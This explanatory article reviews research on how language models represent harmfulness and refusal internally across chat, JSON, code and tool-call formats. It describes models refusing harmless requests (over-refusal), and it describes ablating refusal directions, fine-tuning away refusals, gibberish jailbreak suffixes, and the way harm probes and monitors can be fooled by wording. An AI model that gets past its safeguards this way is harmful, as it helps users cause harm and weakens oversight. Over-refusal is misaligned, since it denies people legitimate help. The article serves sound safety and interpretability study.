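# Is a language model's internal representation of harmfulness the same in every request format?

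## What format invariance means and how it is measured

Developers train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests, but whether a language model refuses depends on a request's format, meaning its surface form, as well as on what it asks for. A model that refuses a request in plain English may comply when it gets the same request in another language, in encoded characters, as a data record, or as a task for software that the model operates. A model is format-invariant if changing a request's format while keeping its intent fixed doesn't change how the model treats it.

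Someone who wants a forged doctor's note to get a day off work can ask a model for it in four formats. In chat, the person asks in a sentence. In JSON, a notation programs use to exchange data as named fields, the request is a short record with one field for the kind of document and another for its purpose. As a code task, it is a half-written function for the model to complete, and the function outputs the note. In the tool-call version, the user asks the model to send the note to the employer using an email function. The intent is the same in all four formats, but if anything the tool call deserves a refusal more, because the note is actually sent.

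Models that refuse a harmful request in chat sometimes act on it when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) took the harmful requests that each of five models had refused in chat, gave the models tools, and sent the same requests again. Command-R-7B made an unsafe tool call on 11% of the requests it had refused, and Qwen3-14B did so on 54%.

There are two possible explanations for a refusal that disappears like this. The model may fail to detect the harm once the request no longer looks like chat, or it may detect the harm as well as before but no longer refuse because of it. The model's responses look the same in both cases, but the repairs are different. Extra training in detecting harmful JSON does little for a model that already detects it, and a monitor that reads the model's internal assessment of harm is useful only if the model makes one. Studies that try to tell the two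 explanations apart therefore look at the numbers inside the model.

In this work, "recognise" means that the model's internal state differs between harmful and benign requests in a way that a simple classifier can detect, and it does not imply understanding.

### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and updates it at each layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part that works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for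 the next word. The request can therefore affect the first word of the answer, such as "Sure" or "Sorry", only through that vector.

A chat template wraps the user's text in markers that open and close the user's turn and announce the assistant's. Two natural places to measure the model's internal representation are the last instruction token, where the user's text ends, and the last prompt token, where the template's closing markers end. The choice affects what is measured. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found mainly harmfulness at the last instruction token and mainly refusal at the last prompt token.

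Refusal comes from safety training, a late stage in which developers adjust the model on examples of harmful requests and the refusals they want. This could produce a general detector of harm, but it could equally well produce one that only works on requests resembling the examples.

The basic tool for finding out is simple arithmetic. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and averages the vectors to get μ_harm. The same procedure on benign requests gives μ_benign. The difference-in-means direction is

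r = (μ_harm − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harm − μ_benign‖

where the double bars stand for length, so that r itself has length one. For a new request with vector x, the projection x · r (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) is a single number that says how far x lies along r. When r contrasts harmful with benign requests, this number serves as a harm score.

Researchers can also change x and watch what the model does. Ablation removes the component along r, and steering adds some more of it, with a strength α:

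ablation: x′ = x − (x · r) r

steering: x′ = x + α r

In a toy residual stream of two numbers, with x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the score is 3. Ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4).

A score measures whether information is present in the activations, while ablation and steering test whether a direction affects behaviour. Neither result implies the other, and the best direction for reading the information may not be the best for changing behaviour. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), if the harmful and benign vectors form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the most accurate linear readout is the difference in means, adjusted for how the activations vary together. Trained probes, the small classifiers that many studies use, estimate that adjusted direction. For true and false statements, however, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023)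 found that the unadjusted difference was about as accurate as a trained probe and more closely tied to the model's output.

Setting a component to zero, as ablation does, may give the vector a value that doesn't occur in normal use. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model produced nonsense after ablation. A refusal that disappears under ablation is therefore evidence only if the model otherwise still works properly.

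### The refusal direction

Most of the work on format and harm builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions from public attack benchmarks and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Doing this at every layer and every template token after the user's text produced many candidate directions.

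They tested each candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and chose the direction whose ablation suppressed refusal most, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to induce refusal of harmless requests, and ablating it had to leave the model's output on harmless requests nearly unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because ablating a direction from the last layers might only block the words "I cannot".

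Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the benchmark JailbreakBench. Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates, and the models produced unsafe text. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. General ability hardly suffered, with an average drop below 1% on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

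The direction that Arditi and colleagues found tells us less about format than their title suggests, because of how they chose their data. They kept only harmful instructions that the model was inclined to refuse and harmless ones that it was inclined to answer. Harm and refusal coincide perfectly in such a sample, so the resulting direction could represent either. They acknowledge this, noting that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". The case at issue here is a model that recognises harm without refusing, which a direction that blends the two cannot identify.

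The same problem affects their one experiment on changed wording. They appended an optimised string of gibberish to 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B would otherwise refuse. This reduced the refusal direction from strongly present to about its level for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. So a change that doesn't alter the request's meaning can remove the signal. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the signal was recognition of harm or a decision to refuse, and it covers only one string on one small model.

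Context may also matter even after a model's refusal direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B and tested the modified model on the 159 standard behaviours of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 79.9% of them when the prompt contained only the request, but on 22.6% when the request followed the model's default system prompt, which contains standing instructions about safety. The Qwen models showed no such gap, and the cause remains unclear.

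Later studies separate harmfulness from refusal, which this design merged. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) estimates a harm direction by comparing harmful with benign requests, and a refusal direction by comparing refused with answered requests among the harmful ones only. Estimating the refusal direction this way requires enough harmful requests of each kind, and a model that refuses nearly all of them in chat leaves too few answered ones.

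### Three claims that "invariant" can make

The claim that a model represents harm the same way in every format could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that harmfulness can be read from the model's internal representation in every format. This is usually tested with AUROC. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) describes how to compute it by forming every possible pair of one positive case and one negative case, then taking the share of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score. Here the positive cases are harmful requests. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

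If a probe trained on JSON requests does well on other JSON requests, information about harmfulness is present in that format. If a probe trained on chat requests also does well on JSON, the information is present and is represented at least partly the same way in both formats. If the chat probe fails on JSON, that is weak evidence on its own that the information is missing, since a probe trained on JSON might still find it.

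The test must also use each format for both harmful and benign requests. If only the harmful requests were in JSON, a probe that responds to curly brackets would reach an AUROC of 1.0 without any information about harm. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) applies every transformation to both classes for this reason.

A stronger claim is that the same direction represents harmfulness in every format. Researchers test it by computing r separately in each format and taking the cosine between the results, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two estimates of the same direction from different halves of the data will not match exactly, so the cosine between them serves as a ceiling for comparisons across formats. Rodríguez and colleagues report ceilings between 0.94 and 0.99 in their eight models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) notes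 that two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.013. A cosine of 0.26 between chat and JSON would therefore be far below the ceiling but twenty times the average for random directions.

A steering test may not be a good substitute for the cosine. If adding the chat direction to a JSON request produces a refusal, this shows that the direction can make the model refuse, but not that the model uses that direction without steering. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of prompt, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine between these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and benign requests in nearly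 the same way.

The third claim, about decisions, is that the same harm score leads to the same response in every format. To test it, researchers plot the refusal rate against the harm score for each format and compare the refusal thresholds, the scores at which the model refuses half the time. If the threshold is higher for tool calls than for chat, the model needs a stronger harm signal before it refuses a tool call.

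Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these claims. They do not even show that refusal depends on harm, since a model that refuses every request in some format also refuses all the harmful ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the refusal rate on benign requests from the rate on harmful requests in the same format, and calls the difference the harm gap. This corrects for indiscriminate refusal, but explaining why the gap shrinks still requires looking inside the model.

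### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

An invented example shows how one of the claims about reading and deciding can be true while the other is false. A model receives six requests, three harmful and three benign, once as chat and once as JSON. The harm scores are as follows.

| Format | Harmful requests | Benign requests | AUROC | Harmful requests above 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
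| Chat | 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |
| JSON | 3, 4, 5 | −2, −1, 0 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |

JSON lowers every score by 3. Within each format, every harmful request still scores higher than every benign one, so all nine pairs are ordered correctly and AUROC is 1.0 for both formats. But a threshold of 4.5, chosen on chat data as halfway between the two groups, catches only one of the three harmful JSON requests. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 for JSON would separate the two groups again. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

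A shift in the other direction causes false alarms. If JSON had raised every score by 3, the benign requests would score 4, 5 and 6, and the same threshold would flag two of them. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends measuring both kinds of failure separately from the ranking, by checking how many attacks a detector catches at its chosen threshold and whether a threshold that gives, say, 5% false alarms on one set of benign prompts gives the same rate on another.

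Luo and colleagues found something like this in real data, using a score built from the model's attention patterns rather than the residual stream. The score had an AUROC of 0.985 on prompts similar to its training data, but 0.850 on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts styled as attempts to get around refusal. F1, which combines how many harmful prompts a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct, fell much further at a fixed threshold, from 0.925 to 0.559. The threshold did fail sooner than the ranking here, but its bad placement accounts for only part of the fall in F1. When Luo and colleagues rescaled the scores using only the original kind of data, F1 rose to 0.667, and the best possible threshold would have given just 0.678. The rest of the fall comes from the weaker ranking and from a different mix of harmful and benign prompts.

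Suppose that 4.5 is the model's own refusal threshold and that the later layers apply it in every format. The model then refuses one out of three harmful JSON requests. A second model's scores on harmful JSON requests stay at 6, 7 and 8, but it refuses JSON requests only above 7.5, so it also refuses one out of three. The two models behave the same way, but the first has a weaker harm signal for JSON requests and the second has a higher refusal threshold for them.

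Even with access to the activations, the distinction between weaker recognition and a stricter threshold depends on the scale used. Some analyses, including some by Rodríguez and colleagues, first subtract each format's average activation to put the formats on one scale. In the table, the average score is 4.5 for chat and 1.5 for JSON. After the subtraction, harmful requests score 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 in both formats, so the drop disappears, but the model's threshold is now 0 for chat and 3 for JSON. The same model therefore appears to recognise harm less strongly in JSON on the raw scale, and to require more evidence of it on the centred scale. Any claim that the threshold moved needs to include the scale on which it moved.

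### When the direction changes and the information survives

In a second invented example, about the cosine, the harmful and benign vectors in JSON form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread s in every direction and centres 6s apart. A researcher probes them with the direction found in chat, whose cosine with the true JSON direction is only 0.26. How well does this probe separate harmful from benign requests?

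Along the chat direction the centres are only 6s × 0.26 = 1.56s apart. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful score exceeds a random benign one. The difference between two such scores has an average of 1.56s and a spread of s√2, since the spreads of two independent quantities combine in that way. This gives

AUROC = Φ(6 × 0.26 / √2) ≈ 0.87

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. It is a case of the general formula that Austin and Steyerberg derive, Φ(d/√2), in which d is the distance between the two averages in units of spread. The true direction would score almost exactly 1.0. So the chat probe loses something, but it still ranks most pairs correctly, and the information itself has not gone anywhere.

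Rodríguez and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.26 between Llama-3.1-70B's harm directions for chat and for tool calls. The chat direction still reached an AUROC of 0.894 on tool-call requests, compared with 0.937 on chat. The model with the highest cosine in their study, gpt-oss-20b at 0.71, had the lowest transfer AUROC, 0.758, partly because harm was harder to read in that model to begin with.

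How much a low cosine lowers the AUROC depends on how far apart the clouds are. At a distance of 2s instead of 6s, the true direction gives an AUROC of about 0.92 and the chat direction only 0.64. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves, for a simple setting, that better alignment gives better separation in the new context when the distance between the classes is fixed, and that a negative cosine reverses the probe's ranking.

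The example's weak point is that it assumes equal spread. Real activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, but an ordinary cosine counts all directions equally. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes for truthfulness across different kinds of statement, in a space of 8,192 dimensions where fewer than 100 accounted for most of the variation. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A cosine that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%. These probes were for truth, not harm, but there is no geometric reason to expect ordinary cosines to do better for harm.

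A low cosine affects ablation much more than reading. If the researcher in the example ablates the chat direction from JSON requests, the distance between the clouds along the true direction shrinks only from 6s to 6s × (1 − 0.26²), or about 5.6s. Any later layer that reads harm along the true direction would be almost unaffected. A probing study of this model would therefore report that the chat direction transfers to JSON, while an ablation study could well report that it does not, and both measurements would be correct.

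## Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals in chat prompts

Harm and refusal coincide in data like that of Arditi and colleagues, but chat models also answer some plainly worded harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues used these mistakes to separate the two signals in ordinary English chat, without relying on differences in format.

Zhao and colleagues found that when they deleted the chat template's closing markers, which follow the user's text, the model refused far fewer harmful requests, although the requests hadn't changed. So refusal seemed to form, at least in some cases, while the model processed the markers. The model has already read the whole request by the last instruction token, so they wanted to know what changes between that token and the last prompt token.

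### Four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues sorted direct instructions into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. None of the instructions used a jailbreak, meaning wording designed to get around refusal. At each layer, they used the activations for the first two groups as reference clusters and checked which cluster each instruction in the other two groups was closer to. A harmful instruction that the model accepted should be closer to the refused harmful instructions if the activations follow harmfulness, and closer to the accepted harmless ones if they follow the model's behaviour.

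At the last instruction token, activations clustered by harmfulness. Harmful instructions that the model answered lay near other harmful instructions, and harmless ones that it refused lay near other harmless ones. At the last prompt token, these mishandled instructions clustered instead by whether the model answered or refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked the three tokens before the closing markers and each of the markers. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mishandled instruction grouped with their true class in every model, so a study that reads activations a token or two away may not find the same signal.

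Zhao and colleagues point out another possible reading, in which the activations at the last prompt token still represent harmfulness but the model has misclassified the instructions it mishandles. A harmful instruction misclassified as harmless would then lie near the harmless ones, and the model would answer it. Clustering alone can't rule this out, because the instructions end up in the same places under either reading.

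### The reply inversion task

The paper's harm direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token, and its refusal direction comes from the last prompt token. The two are nearly perpendicular in Llama2, with a cosine of around 0.1. But steering the model along either one makes it refuse harmless requests, as one would expect if recognising harm normally leads to refusal. Ordinary steering therefore can't show which direction carries which signal.

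The reply inversion task gets around this by having the model signal harm with a word of agreement, whereas in ordinary chat it would respond to a harmful request with a word of refusal. The prompt describes what the user wants, such as to bake a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues then steered along each direction and recorded how the answer changed.

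| Request in the question | Answer without steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harm direction makes the model refuse in ordinary chat, opening with words like "Sorry", but answer "Certainly" in the inversion task. Both are the right response to a harmful request in their setting, so the direction can't just be a push towards certain words.

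The refusal direction behaves differently. Adding it for the harmful request changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. A direction that represented harm would have left the answer as "Certainly". The harmless request is less informative about the refusal direction because the answer was already "No", and a push towards "No" would leave it unchanged however harmful the model judged the request to be.

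A reader of the online write-up objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since a model that really refused would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that they call it the refusal direction because it brings out words that express refusal in context. They said that if the prompt didn't force a choice between two words, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No". This suggests a fairly shallow signal, tied to how an answer begins. If so, it may work less well in formats where the answer doesn't begin with a sentence, such as a tool call.

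### When refusal fails and the harm signal remains

The same measurements give a first answer to whether a jailbroken model fails to represent a request as harmful, or does represent it as harmful and complies anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall on jailbreak prompts, while the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak and was weaker for others. Since the result varies even within English chat, there is little reason to expect a single answer for all formats.

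Zhao and colleagues used the surviving harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster that its activations fall into at the last instruction token. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to flag unsafe content, on harmful prompts that the chat model had failed to refuse. On persuasion prompts, which argue for compliance, Latent Guard in Qwen2 was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. This is one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two detectors were closer across all the attack types. Accuracy on successful attacks doesn't measure false alarms, since a detector that flagged everything would score 100%, so they also tested harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. They report that Latent Guard did especially well on these.

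Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, which reversed their refusals but left the internal harm signal largely unchanged. The training evidently changed how the models respond to harm much more than whether they detect it. *HARC*, a 2026 fine-tuning method, is meant to link the harm and refusal signals.

Other work also suggests that the harm signal doesn't depend on refusal. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) linearly separated harmful from harmless requests in all 12 models. Some were base models, which have had no chat or safety training, and others had their refusals removed by ablation.

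*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracks OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, throughout its training. By the end of pretraining, the long first stage on general text, the model had a stable set of directions for moral content. Later training rotated these directions once, by about 40 degrees, and otherwise preserved them. The refusal direction had only a weak counterpart in the base model, with a cosine of 0.155 to the nearest equivalent, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.070 for comparable random directions. This would explain why fine-tuning can remove refusal so easily, since the model learns refusal late and the underlying moral knowledge much earlier.

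Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal in OLMo-3 depends on, using 42 pairs of matched requests. The test copies part of the activations from one request into its partner and measures how far the model's response shifts to match. As the copied part grew from a single harm direction to the wider set of moral directions, the model's moral judgements shifted further, but its refusals shifted no further than they had with the harm direction alone. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and little on the other moral directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal drew on broader moral content. The sample was too small to draw a conclusion for Qwen2.5-7B.

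### Why the token position matters for format

Suppose a model refuses fewer harmful requests when they arrive as tool calls than as chat, and a researcher finds that the harm score read from the last prompt token is also lower for tool calls. If activations at that token mostly follow the model's behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues found, the lower score may only reflect the lower refusal rate. The researcher would get the same result from a model that recognised the harm perfectly, and so can't conclude from the score that the model recognises harm less well in tool calls.

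A null result at the end of the prompt is also hard to interpret because the activations there effectively use few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effective number of dimensions at the template token where the model turns from the prompt to its answer. It was between about 8 and 15 in four models from different families, compared with more than 33 at positions inside the text in the three models with a reported comparison. With so few dimensions, the usual test for moral content stopped working. In OLMo-3, random directions with matching variance could score higher on it than directions known to carry moral content. Failing to find harm at this token therefore shows only that a representation of harm isn't visible there, not that the model lacks one.

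Reading the last instruction token as well is the obvious remedy, though that position has a serious problem of its own. Comparing the two positions could show whether a model's harm score falls in a new format or only its refusal score does.

### The last-token confound

The residual stream at any position carries a lot of information about the token there. If harmful instructions in a dataset tend to end differently from harmless ones, the difference in means at the last instruction token will partly reflect their different endings. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report encountering this problem in an appendix to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which studies a different question.

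Chang and colleagues used 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for a dataset differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order. All the models then received the same safety training. For each pretraining run, Chang and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last instruction token, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The direction was the difference in means between 256 harmful instructions from attack benchmarks and 256 harmless ones from Alpaca, at layer 13 of 16.

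They then projected a large set of prompts onto this direction and asked how much of the variation in the scores came from the token that ended each instruction. The measure is called η² (eta squared). It groups the prompts by final token and compares the variation between groups with the total:

η² = Σₖ nₖ (s̄ₖ − s̄)² / Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²

Here sᵢ is the score of prompt i, s̄ is the average over all prompts, and s̄ₖ is the average over the nₖ prompts that end in token k. Suppose two prompts end in a full stop and score 1 and 1.4, while two others end in the same word and score 5 and 5.4. The group averages are 1.2 and 5.2, and the overall average is 3.2. η² is then 16/16.16, or 0.99, which means the final token alone is enough to predict a prompt's score almost exactly.

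In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, η² was between 0.97 and 0.99. η² can be high by chance if many prompts have unique endings, but that can't be the reason here, because the other four runs scored only 0.03 to 0.05. A likely source of the problem is the instructions that defined the direction. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

For 21 of the 25 datasets, harm scores from separate pretraining runs correlated at about 0.99 across prompts, mostly because of the same confound, the prompts' final punctuation. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average score for each final token, the correlation fell to 0.74. Without this correction, the result would look like strong evidence that models trained from scratch arrive at the same representation of harm. The runs share something beyond prompt endings, but nobody has shown that it is harmfulness.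 It is also unknown what the direction picks up in the four exceptional runs.

This doesn't quite show that the direction fails to separate harmful from harmless requests, because Chang and colleagues mainly analyse 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are all harmful and so vary little in harmfulness. An AUROC for harmful against benign requests with matched endings would have tested this more directly. Still, a harm score determined almost entirely by the last token is a poor measure of how strongly a model recognises harm in one prompt compared with another.

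Prompt endings could explain the clustering result of Zhao and colleagues. If the harmful instructions that the models accepted came from the same sources as those they refused, the two groups probably ended in similar ways, and they would lie close together at the last instruction token whether or not the model registered any harm. The reply inversion result is much harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that represented only the difference between a word and a full stop would turn "No" into "Certainly" when the question is about harm. Zhao and colleagues also worked with larger models, in which the last token may matter less. Most plausibly, their direction contains a real harm component mixed with an unknown amount of information about endings. The harm component is enough for steering to work, but the ending can still distort the scores of individual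 prompts.

The problem is worse for comparisons between formats, since changing the format usually changes the last token. A JSON record ends in a closing bracket whether or not the request is harmful. If a direction found from chat prompts partly reflects how those prompts end, it would separate harmful from benign requests less well in JSON, and every score might also shift by a constant. Both effects would look like weaker recognition of harmfulness. A study can guard against this by matching the endings of harmful and benign prompts within each format, or by subtracting the average for each final token, as Chang and colleagues did.

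The refusal direction did better on the same check. The instruction's final token explained between 19% and 57% of the variation in refusal scores at the last prompt token. More importantly, when two models differed in their refusal scores on a prompt, the model with the higher score tended to refuse it more often. The correlation was 0.575 before the correction for endings and 0.580 after it. For the harm direction, the same correlation never exceeded 0.14.

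### One checkpoint is one pretraining run

Chang and colleagues mainly asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that is vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They made two safety-trained versions of each of the 75 base models, changing only the order of the training examples, for a total of 150 models. They collected 20 responses from each model to every jailbreak prompt and, for each pair of models, correlated how often the two failed to refuse each prompt.

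Two models built on the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984, after a correction for sampling noise. Models from different pretraining runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and models trained on different data at 0.779. Almost all of the drop therefore comes from repeating the pretraining, not from changing the data. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety training changed, but in 27% when the pretraining run changed. However, the data accounted for roughly half of the variation in how often a model failed overall, although the uncertainty on that figure is very wide.

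Most studies of format and harm examine one released checkpoint of each model. A format wraps a request in other text, much as a jailbreak template does, and a format that defeats refusal in one checkpoint might not do so in another run of the same training. The same pattern in several models is therefore stronger evidence than a large effect in one. Chang and colleagues studied only small models from one family, and larger models may vary less between runs. Nobody is likely to test this soon, because it requires pretraining the same large model several times.

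### Whether refusal is one direction

Chang and colleagues also transferred refusal scores between models from different pretraining runs. For each prompt, they changed one model's score along its own refusal direction to match the other model's score. The two models had behaved less similarly than two copies of the same run do, and the transfer closed about half (0.492) of that gap. When they assigned the scores to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike. A single number per prompt evidently captures much of what determines refusal, but far from all of it.

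Joad and colleagues found 11 distinct refusal directions that had much the same effect when used for steering. They tested these directions on 200 prompts, drawn equally from the four groups that Zhao and colleagues had used, so each unsteered model handled exactly half of the prompts correctly. Steering made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not, and accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% for every direction in all three models. So the directions raise or lower the tendency to refuse without making the model any better at telling which requests it should refuse. The style of refusal varied with the direction. Some directions produced warnings about safety or the law, and others produced short statements of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

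Ablation gave different results. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time and counted how many refusals of harmful prompts disappeared. They then did the same with a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories.

| Model | Refusals removed by a single category's direction | Refusals removed by the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
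| Gemma-2-9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

In Gemma, ablating the mixed direction removed four fifths of refusals, but no single category's direction came close to removing most of them. If refusal were literally one direction, any good estimate of it would have done so. Joad and colleagues explain this by breaking the activations down into many features that are each active only occasionally. The categories share a small core of refusal features, and each category adds some of its own. Steering with any of the directions activates enough of the core to cause a refusal, but ablating one leaves enough of the core in place for refusal to continue. The single direction that Arditi and colleagues found came from a mixture of attack benchmarks, which may partly explain why removing it worked so well.

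A refusal direction estimated from chat prompts may cause refusals when added to JSON requests but fail to remove such refusals when ablated. Joad and colleagues read the activations just before the answer begins, so their results concern refusal and don't show how the model represents harm earlier in the prompt.

Refusals of harmless requests may work differently from refusals of harmful ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B texts inside task instructions, such as to translate a sentence or classify its sentiment. The refusal directions for harmful requests were similar across tasks, and a single direction captured 79.7% of the set. Over-refusals, where the model declines a legitimate task because the text looks sensitive, had no common direction. They lay close to the answered requests for the same task, and their average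 direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the one for harmful requests.

Ablating the common direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, but cut over-refusals only from 55% to 25%. Adjusting the activations separately for each task eliminated over-refusals and left 30% of harmful requests refused. Correcting over-refusal with one general adjustment therefore reduces safety more than necessary, though the targeted method also made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

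Maskey and colleagues based these results on small samples of 75 refusals of harmful requests and 48 over-refusals. All of the over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis, so the claim that over-refusal varies by task rests mainly on a comparison of two tasks. The claim also depends on what counts as a legitimate task. One of their examples of over-refusal is declining to translate a question about making a toxic gas at home, which some developers would want the model to do. When they extended the work to 12 tasks, they found that the model refused the same text under some task instructions and not others, and that the refusal directions for different tasks separated. The single direction for harmful requests therefore looks less universal than it did with five tasks.

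## Whether probes read harm or wording

The prompt endings that distorted the harm direction are one case of a wider problem. Harmful and benign requests in a dataset usually also differ in author, length and sentence pattern, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell them apart. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for harmful requests rely mostly on such differences.

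They trained probes on the last token's activations in the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested each probe on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three datasets not used in training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only benign ones. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

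| Harmful training data | Familiar data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

One probe on Gemma-3-27B missed every HarmBench request. Larger models did no better than small ones, and probes on earlier layers failed in much the same way. All of these requests, old and new, are ordinary English text. If a probe can fail this badly without a change of format, its failure on JSON or code is not enough to show that the format caused the problem.

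### Three tests for reliance on wording

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns, and ran three tests to check. In the first, they replaced the probe with a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and benign training prompts. On familiar data it was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%, so word counts alone are enough to solve the training task. The probes may still solve it differently, since two methods can both score near 100% for different reasons. Unseen datasets would have allowed a better comparison, but Wang and colleagues compared the two methods only on familiar data.

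For the second test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless and kept the sentence pattern, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had classified at least 98.6% of the original prompts correctly, but they labelled only 8% to 37% of the cleaned requests as benign. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned requests without changing their meaning, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them as benign. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had been responding to the typical phrasing of harmful instructions.

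The recovery after rewording is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that labels anything unfamiliar as benign would also score 100% on reworded benign requests. The results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that these probes tend to do this. Wang and colleagues don't report rewording the harmful originals as well, which would have shown whether this tendency explains the recovery. The cleaning may also have been incomplete. They asked GPT-4o for substitutes that looked or sounded like the original words, and one example turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which a model might reasonably treat as a misspelling of something suspicious.

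The third test is simpler and more convincing. It uses XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. A tendency to call unfamiliar text benign can't explain this result, because it would have produced fewer false alarms. These particular probes depend heavily on wording.

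### What a failed probe shows about the model

Wang and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack a general representation of harm, and one of their results counts against that conclusion. When they asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each of four datasets. Gemma-3-4B identified 98.5% of HarmBench requests as harmful, while the two probes on its activations had detected 29.5% and 7.5%. A model computes its answer from its activations, so they must contain the necessary information by the time it answers.

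This argument has two limits. The direct question is part of the input, so the model may assess harm only because someone asked. Also, Wang and colleagues report these results for the original datasets but not for the cleaned requests or XSTest, so alarming words could have helped the models too.

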